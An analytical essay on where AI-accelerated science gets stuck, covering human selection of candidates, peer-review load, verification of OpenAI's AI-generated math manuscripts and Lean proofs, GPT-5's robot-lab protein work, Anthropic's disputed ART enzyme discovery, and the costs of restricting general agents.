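Chemists had to cut 4,831 computer-filtered candidates to 90 before the MIT team could make any of its second set of antibiotic molecules. At two minutes each, this would have taken about 160 hours, or four working weeks. At the same pace, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to look over GNoME's 380,000 crystals. Software can keep producing candidates, but people still choose which ones to test, check whether the results are right, and add the sound ones to what their field knows and teaches. Any of these jobs could become the bottleneck.

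### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers which factors would limit how much AI can speed up research. All eight thought that assimilation by the scientific community would be a limit, which two called moderate, four major and two crucial. The paper's abstract says that all eight identified a "critical bottleneck", which overstates the two moderate answers.

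Eight people are too few to show much, since even in a random sample, eight out of eight would fit any true share from about 68% upwards. They weren't a random sample, because each had led a project that reached a high-impact journal. Hebenstreit and colleagues also describe assimilation mainly as scientists' ability to adapt to new tools. So a biologist who expects colleagues to be slow to adopt AI may have no view on whether they could keep up with many more findings.

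Most of the eight researchers rated human strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit. That fits poorly with DeBardeleben's expectation that choosing questions will become a bottleneck, but the researchers were thinking of past projects they had led, where someone had already chosen the question.

### Choosing what to test

How well people choose what to test matters far more than how long they take, since good judgment raises the success rate just as a good assay does. The time spent choosing is rarely a problem because testing takes so much longer, as when two minutes' thought about a crystal is followed by a day in the furnace.

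AI systems are not yet reliable judges of ideas. DeBardeleben describes an experiment on ranking hypotheses in which a score based on the model's own confidence beat asking a language model to judge them, but neither method was close to dependable. The hypotheses came from published papers, so ranking them may have been easier than ranking new ones. He also warns that the hypotheses on a list can each look good while all resting on the same mistaken assumption, and suggests that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose the mistake.

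In May 2025 MIT asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had seemed to measure the value of human judgement directly, saying it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, had reported in late 2024 on more than a thousand materials scientists at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI design tool to its teams in random order. He claimed that the scientists discovered many more materials with the tool, and that the best of them gained most because they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Prominent economists praised the work before MIT's announcement.

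MIT has disowned the paper's data, so the figures are not evidence for or against the idea that expert judgement decides who gains from AI. That idea may well be true, but the remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the MIT chemists' hand-picked shortlist.

### Where scientists who use AI go

Larger studies can show which topics AI users work on, though they can't observe judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it found about 311,000 (0.75%). On a sample labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false matches.

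| Measure | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Papers a researcher publishes each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations a researcher receives each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.3 years instead of 8.7 |
| Junior scientists on a team | 1.99 instead of 2.89 |
| Established scientists on a team | 3.58 instead of 4.01 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
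| Scientists' engagement with one another | 22% lower |

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then calculating how widely a batch of papers spread out. The AI papers were more tightly bunched in all six sciences, and in over 70% of some two hundred smaller fields. Hao and colleagues describe this in their abstract as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers make up only 0.75% of the literature, too little to have narrowed the whole by nearly 5%. The result is better read as a warning about what could happen if most research came to look like the AI papers.

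The individual gains probably come partly from AI and partly from which scientists adopted it. Scientists who were already productive, or who worked where data were plentiful, had more reason to take up AI. The gains persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they couldn't observe many other differences between those scientists.

They attribute the bunching to AI users going where the data are. AI's spread across topics was closely related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact. Drug companies already crowd around a few well-studied targets, and tools that work best on well-studied problems could make the crowding worse. If so, the software would influence which questions scientists study by making some easier to answer.

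The figures also allow a rough estimate of the load on reviewers. Suppose every paper needs three reviews and its authors owe them to the system. The average team in the study had 6.9 people without AI and 5.6 with it, so each author's share of the reviewing rises by about a quarter per paper. With three times as many papers, it rises to

3.02 × (6.90 ÷ 5.57) ≈ 3.7 times

what it was. This assumes that everybody who adopted AI would gain as much as the early users did, which is unlikely. Even a much smaller gain would add reviews, though, and nobody has more hours in which to write them.

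### Seventeen weeks for six hours' work

Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study that found reviewers spend about six hours on each round of a review. Another study found that peer review took 17 weeks. Most of that time is waiting. An AI system that helped a reviewer finish in one hour instead of six would save five hours out of 17 weeks, unless it also led the reviewer to start sooner.

Waiting times grow quickly once a system is full. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month, the most its reviewers can handle. If submissions rise to 120, the backlog grows by 20 papers a month, and after a year a new paper waits 2.4 months longer than before. The wait keeps growing until authors give up, editors reject more papers unread, or reviewers get faster. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, quotes an analysis that compares AI in science to "adding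 lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth".

Scientists can bypass peer review by posting preprints, but each reader then has to do the checking that two or three reviewers would have done for everyone.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematical results don't require experiments on materials, animals or patients, so once a model produces them, checking is nearly all that remains to be done. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

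Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the AI result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win "an instant Fields Medal", the top prize for mathematicians under 40, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a wrong sign, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, and the true error rate is at least that high, because people can only report errors in papers they have read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and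 some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

If a specialist needs a week to read one manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take about 15 working years. Mathematicians as a group could get through that, since it is one week each for 722 specialists. But for a narrow problem, there may be only a handful of people in the world who can judge the proof, and they have their own research to do. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*.

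Bad writing makes the texts slower to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, Infobae reports, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection and couldn't understand it.

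On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound. It has not yet released the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of it before releasing it. At ten pages a day, one reader would need 115 working days to read it. Until the proof is released, other mathematicians can't check it or build on it.

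### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof automates much of this checking. A person or, increasingly, an AI system translates the theorem and its proof into a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, readers don't need to follow the argument, only to check that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper and that the definitions it relies on are the usual ones.

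Tools can greatly reduce how much of a Lean proof people need to check. In one Lean project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, the main theorem depends on 227 linked definitions and results. A tool picked out 14 of them (6%) for a person to check for meaning, according to *LeanReviewBench* (2026).

That last human check is easy to get wrong. *LeanReviewBench* gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits the requirement, as OpenAI's own notes acknowledge. An omission like this strengthens a theorem that all objects of some kind have a property, but weakens a theorem that an object with certain features exists. The kernel will accept the weaker theorem just as readily.

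Something similar happened with OpenAI's best-known result, its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Four weeks after OpenAI released it, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Either way, no computer had checked the proof in the paper, and a reader who trusted the Lean code would have thought one had.

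Formal proofs also cover less than half of the October release. OpenAI says about 42% of the top-line results have one. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that The Economist counted 127 papers with formal proof code, or 18% of the manuscripts. The two counts use different units, since a family of several papers needs only one formal proof of its main result.

AI may soon be able to translate whole research papers into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that does this, and every project it generated passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Those checks show that the proofs are valid, but not that they prove what the papers claim, so the reliability of the translations also depends on the agents' separate check on meaning.

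### Using a result that nobody understands

A correct theorem is useful even if nobody can follow its proof, because later proofs can rely on it. Science often uses results before anyone understands them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. If abundant AI results were merely hard to understand, other people or AI systems could still build on them.

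*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that opaque proofs leave later researchers to work out what a result depends on and which parts of it are essential. Peter Woit of Columbia University goes further in his blog post *Slopocalypse*. He argues that mathematicians reward each other for solving open problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI collected the rewards without supplying the understanding. Someone who wants to use a theorem in engineering or cryptography will care less about understanding it than Woit does. In drug development, understanding has practical value, since knowing why a molecule failed helps chemists design the next one.

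Mathematicians may also absorb the results faster than the first reactions suggest. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) appeared in the same month as the release and searches 38 of the 372 families for ideas that mathematicians could reuse elsewhere.

In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers had smaller teams, with 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. DeBardeleben notes that junior scientists learn to recognise a suspicious result by running routine analyses for somebody senior, work that agents now do. If laboratories stop training people this way, they could run short of good checkers in ten or fifteen years, when they would have the most results to check.

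### AI as a referee

AI could do the reading too, and it has already caught errors that people missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker built on leading AI models, which refereed eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the papers were corrected.

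Other AI referees missed errors that OSVerify caught. When the mathematician Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture, a second OpenAI system, Codex, reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it.

One case could be bad luck. If each review has an even chance of catching an error, three independent reviews miss it one time in eight. But models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Suppose 20% of errors are invisible to all of them. Then the chance that three reviews miss an error is

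0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.3

and a hundred reviews would still miss 20%. A referee that works differently, such as Lean's kernel or a human specialist, adds more than another opinion of the same kind. Nor does OSVerify's perfect score on the eleven preprints show that it found all the mistakes in them.

False alarms also matter. When Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". That answer saved her a lot of reading if it was right, but could have led somebody to throw away a breakthrough if it was wrong. If 72 of the 722 manuscripts contain a serious error, an AI referee that flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones will flag 130 papers, half of them wrongly, and miss seven bad ones. Specialists who read only the flagged papers would do less than a fifth of the work, but they would accept seven false theorems without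 checking them.

Evidence from other sciences is thinner. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite experiments by journal editors in which AI reviews were accurate enough to help, and others in which AI found several mathematical and conceptual errors but missed some. They conclude that people still need to do the main review for now. Only three of their eight researchers found it plausible that the publication process could speed up a hundredfold.

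A referee in an experimental science also can't check everything from the text. Toner-Rodgers's paper was well written and its numbers seemed to make sense, but the problem was where the data came from. An AI system that read it would have had the same pages as the economists who admired it. For laboratory work, the equivalent of a Lean certificate would be raw data signed by the instrument, or a second laboratory that repeats the experiment. Repeating the experiment puts the work back in the queue for experiments.

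### Finding where the work waits

Dates would probably be the easiest evidence to collect on what slows research down. A laboratory could record when software proposed each candidate, when a person approved it, when an instrument became free and when somebody acted on the result. If candidates wait for approval while instruments are idle, human choice is the bottleneck. If approved candidates wait for instruments, the bottleneck is experiments. Results left unread for months would suggest that scientists can't absorb them fast enough. Self-driving laboratories probably log most of these dates already.

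Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because checking a result requires no experiment. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops on major AI results. It could choose at random which families get a workshop, or which get a paid expert reader and a well-written explanation, and leave the rest alone. The outcome would be whether an independent specialist had confirmed or refuted the main result within a year. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share confirmed or refuted would take about 97 families in each group, and the collection has 372. If the extra help made no difference, human reading wouldn't be the bottleneck. A longer follow-up could count how many new papers built on each family.

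The formally proved results are useful for testing AI referees. Researchers could take manuscripts whose text and Lean code match, plant an error in some, and ask the referee to find it. A referee that caught all of 59 planted errors would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include papers that mathematicians later withdrew, if the model hadn't seen the withdrawals.

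The question Toner-Rodgers claimed to have answered is still open, but a chemistry department could answer a small version of it by testing whether chemists or a model pick better candidates. Software would produce one long list, and the chemists and the model would each choose the same number from it. A robot, or a colleague who didn't know who had chosen which, would make and test them all. If 30% of one side's picks worked and 10% of the other's, about 62 picks from each would usually be enough to show the difference. An outside group should hold the raw data from the first day.

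## Whether general agents remove these bottlenecks or meet them too

Amodei argues that an AI system able to do all of a biologist's work would also speed up slow laboratories, trials and factories. Until recently nobody could check this, but in 2026 AI companies published several projects in which a general model planned laboratory work. In one of them, robots carried out the plans.

### GPT-5 and a robot laboratory

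*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston, to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. Scientists do this by breaking open bacteria and mixing the contents, called lysate, with DNA for the protein they want, plus salts, sugars and chemical building blocks. There are too many possible mixtures to test them all.

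GPT-5, a general model OpenAI released in August 2025, chose the ingredients for each well on plates with 384 tiny wells. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots filled the wells, usually left the mixtures for 20 hours, measured how brightly the test protein glowed, and returned the data to GPT-5 for the next round. Six rounds took six months and used 480 plates with about 29,500 mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe.

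The paper's figures show where the saving came from.

| | Best published recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Lysate, share of the mixture | 30% | 25% |
| DNA concentration | 8.7 nM | 5 nM |
| Cost of lysate and DNA per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Cost of everything else per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Total cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

About five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. But Ginkgo's staff had fixed those two amounts by writing protocols in which the robots added the same volume of each to every well. GPT-5 found mixtures that produced more protein from those amounts.

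People also helped by redesigning the DNA and improving the lysate after the third round. Before the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best published recipe. Performance jumped in that round, but the changes came together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were important in the published recipe before it had access to the paper. Only two of its 480 plates had fundamental design errors.

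Earlier teams had used machine learning on the same problem, and the optimisers in ordinary self-driving laboratories are built for it. Smith and colleagues compared their result with the published recipe, but that comparison doesn't show how an ordinary optimiser would have done with the same robots. The optimiser would have been limited to the ingredients on its list, whereas GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ones, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. A biochemist could also have proposed new ingredients.

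Biology took up little of the project's time. If all the plates in a round ran together, the six 20-hour incubations took five days out of six months. Much of the rest probably went on practical work, such as diluting ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately and buying the ones GPT-5 specified. The last three rounds took only two months, so there was plenty of time to save, but better planning and more staff might have saved much of it without a more capable model.

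### Choosing the next experiment

The most direct way for an agent to save time is to pick better experiments, so that it needs fewer rounds. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a second language model in the role of a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs, but its scores did not clearly predict which would do well. In the next two rounds the team chose among the valid designs at random, and the cost kept falling.

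Language models may also fail to learn from experimental results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results they gave AI agents. The agents often chose the same experiments as before, so they were probably relying on their training. This would be a serious flaw in an agent meant to explore something new. The same test on the Ginkgo system would show how much of its progress came from the 29,500 results.

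Hur and Lee propose an agent-run laboratory designed to avoid the problem. A language model would suggest promising regions to explore and rule out experiments that the equipment can't do, while a conventional statistical model learned from the results. A second component would save instrument time by replacing some slow tests with quick ones. In metal printing, for example, a quick hardness test can often predict a part's tensile strength, so the agent would order the slow tensile test only when it wasn't confident in the prediction. If the quick test were enough for 80% of samples, the slow instrument could handle five times as many.

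This is still a plan with no experimental results. It would compare the agent with human choices, random choices and an ordinary optimiser on the same budget of experiments, which is the comparison the Ginkgo project needed.

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents that played a lead scientist and several specialists. The agents decided to modify existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, by combining three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold. Human scientists tested 92 designs, and two bound better to recent variants of the virus while still binding the original. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite the researchers' claim that this took a fraction of the usual time. The agents saved time on planning and programming, and a human team that already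 had such specialists would have saved less.

Anthropic's protein work has the same structure. Adaptyv Bio, which tests designed proteins, describes three layers: a general model plans the campaign, specialised models design the proteins, and an automated laboratory measures them. Anthropic reports that 22–35% of the designs bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% in typical campaigns. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic published the results itself, but two outside laboratories tested the proteins.

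On those figures, a laboratory needs three to five designs for each binder instead of seven to ten. Laboratories test such designs in one batch, so this saves money more than time. Anthropic also compared its designs with past contest entries. The designs did better for most targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, although in four of the six contests the model had access to the entries, with instructions not to start from them. Anthropic calls a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug.

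A chemical analysis better shows what generality adds. The Next Web reports that a contract laboratory delivered its finished report on a sample four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs 30 to 60 minutes for such an analysis, so nearly all of the four days was waiting. Claude finished in under 25 minutes, including the time it took to work out the data's undocumented file format. A narrow program would have needed somebody to write a converter. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool presents agents as a way to clear the analysis and coordination work that causes such delays and can stretch research into years.

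### A search through 200,000 genes

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) makes the boldest claim for agents so far. It reports that the company's agents found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries of this sort, and the company points out that the discovery of CRISPR also began when someone noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

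Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 genes and narrowed them to about 3,500 and then to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed that one of the genes, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had evenly spaced repeats beside it. Anthropic named the system ART.

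The company says an expert would need weeks or months for the search. The agents ran for up to 20,000 hours in total, about ten years of a person's working time, so they were fast only because so many ran at once. Software has been able to find repeats of this kind since the 2000s, but a person would have had to choose to run it on these genes and then look through the results.

After the search, the work slowed to the usual pace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists did all the experiments. They found in data from a 2022 study of an infected bacterium that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the scientists have not shown that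 the enzyme works, that it uses those RNAs, or that the system can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Scripps News. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year ago using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biology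 team had no access to them.

Both could be telling the truth. A Stanford team independently described a comparable system, which suggests that several groups could have made this kind of discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) treats the question as open. Anthropic could help settle it by letting an outside auditor search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts.

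Mestre's four years included experiments and other research, and he used Claude for much of that time, so the agents did not do four years' work in 21 hours. If his account is right, the discovery was already in an unpublished manuscript, and the bottleneck was getting from there to publication. Agents or a couple of colleagues could have helped him finish the paper sooner.

### Hands at the bench

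Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) complained in *Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI* that AI scientists were confined to virtual environments while automated laboratories followed rigid, preset routines. The Ginkgo project connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory but kept the routine rigid. Its researchers chose not to let GPT-5 write the robots' instructions because they didn't want to spend the project debugging those instructions.

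Newer models still struggle to plan routine laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design a piece of DNA and write a protocol for assembling it, one of the most common jobs in molecular biology. Pass rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ranged from 15% to 44%, depending on the model, its settings and the measure. Each attempt at a protocol cost about $2 or less. Generating many protocols is useful if someone can identify a good one before going to the bench, but testing each one by experiment can take up to a week.

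Advice from a model may not be enough when people lack practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of those with model help and 7% of those without it completed the main set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have failed to detect even a tripling of the completion rate nearly one time in three. The models also dated from mid-2025, and they advised people instead of controlling robots.

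### Trials, regulators and factories

None of these agent projects has reached a trial in people. Anthropic has started its own drug programme for neglected diseases, but R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of its life sciences leaders, did not say what the company would do with promising candidates. A drugmaker would begin trials at that point. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without more laboratory and trial capacity, automating idea generation "will merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". If laboratories sped up and trials didn't, the backlog would move to trials.

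Agents can probably help trials most by shortening the gaps between phases, which add up to about 20 months per drug. Narrow predictors can do little about these gaps because the delay comes from contracts, decisions and documents. If agents halved the gaps, a drug would arrive about ten months sooner, which is 8.5% of Sertkaya's 117-month path. Companies closed the gaps for COVID-19 vaccines without agents, but with government help.

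Narrow tools have the advantage with regulators. Under its draft procedure, the FDA judges a model for one defined use, which suits software that scores liver biopsies and always takes the same kind of input. A general agent may take different steps each time, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Agents can still draft applications and could build a narrow model for the FDA to assess.

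A manufacturing result may not carry over to a different container or product. The cheapest recipe from the Ginkgo project made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in 384-well plates, the lowest plate yield of the six best recipes. The reaction volume was the same, so the difference probably came from how much oxygen reached the liquid. The team also tried another of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, and only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that the work needed human oversight.

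An agent could run a new search for each protein and each kind of vessel, which is an advantage while a test uses a fiftieth of a millilitre. In a thousand-litre tank, each run is so expensive that nobody can test 29,500 recipes, and the agent, like an engineer, has to choose from a handful of results.

### When nothing physical is in the way

General agents probably face obstacles besides physical experiments, because they also fell short in a test of computer science research, where experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

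Two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often agents fail, since two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. Researchers may also judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the agents did the engineering well without producing research that experts accepted, and experts had to spend time finding that out. In the enzyme dispute, people also had to work out who knew what and when, which the agents could not do for them.

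### Comparing the two kinds of system

The table sets the agents' record against what people could have done with narrow tools.

| Step | Effect of agents so far | People with narrow tools instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Shortened, sometimes from weeks to a day | Often possible, but they need a specialist for each tool |
| Running experiments | Robots ran more of them; incubation took as long as before | Equally possible with the same robots |
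| Trials | Not reached | Can help pick patients, but not close the gaps between phases |
| Regulation | Not tested, apart from help with documents | Ahead, because the FDA can assess a fixed tool |
| Manufacture | A cheaper recipe at tiny scale | Probably possible with an ordinary optimiser |
| Human checking | More results waiting for experts | Narrower outputs, usually easier to test |

The entries for narrow tools are judgements, since nobody has yet run the two approaches side by side. The approaches also overlap in each project. The agents that designed proteins used narrow models to do it, and the people in the "narrow" column would often use a chatbot to write their code.

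Jones finds that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them, which in principle favours general agents. So far, however, agents have mostly added tasks at the start of the process, where narrow predictors had already contributed the most.

### What giving up general agents would cost

Patients may lose fairly little in the near term if developers stop short of highly autonomous general AI, as Aguirre and others want. In the earlier example of a drug trial with five years of follow-up, the most capable agents would finish the whole project in 60.6 months, only 11 months sooner than narrow tools that doubled the speed of everything except the follow-up. People could choose to accept that delay for the sake of safety.

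Agents could save more time by inventing a way to shorten the follow-up. If they found a blood test that showed after one year what now takes five, the same project would take 12.6 months. That would save more than four times as much time as the extra speed alone could. As with any surrogate endpoint, scientists would first have to check the test against real outcomes, but only once for each disease.

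This means the harm from a ban could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose regulators approve 50 new medicines a year, and methods invented by agents would double this after eight years of development and checking. A ten-year ban would cause no loss during its first eight years. Patients would then miss 50 medicines a year for ten years, or 500 in all. If scientists with narrow tools found the same methods five years later than agents would have, the loss would be 250.

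Supporters of a ban can reply that it need not cover most of what agents have achieved. GPT-5 filled in a plate design within limits that people had written, and people decided what to do with the results, so even a rule based on Aguirre's definition of AGI might allow it. The ban would rule out a more independent system, whose benefits nobody has yet demonstrated. Supporters can also cite Aguirre's point that the world can reverse a ban but not a catastrophe.

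Advocates of agents can answer that patients who die during the wait can't be brought back either, and that evidence from GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 is a poor guide to what later systems will do. Narrow tools also depend on people to find a way past the slow step, which took about ten years for hepatitis C.

The most relevant evidence would be a method that agents largely invented and other laboratories adopted because it shortened their experiments. A better molecule wouldn't show the same thing, since narrow predictors already help with those. ART could become an example if it turns out to edit genes. Scientists took about 25 years to get from the first CRISPR repeats to an editing tool. If agents helped do the same with ART in five, going without them would seem to slow science much more, regardless of who first noticed the repeats.
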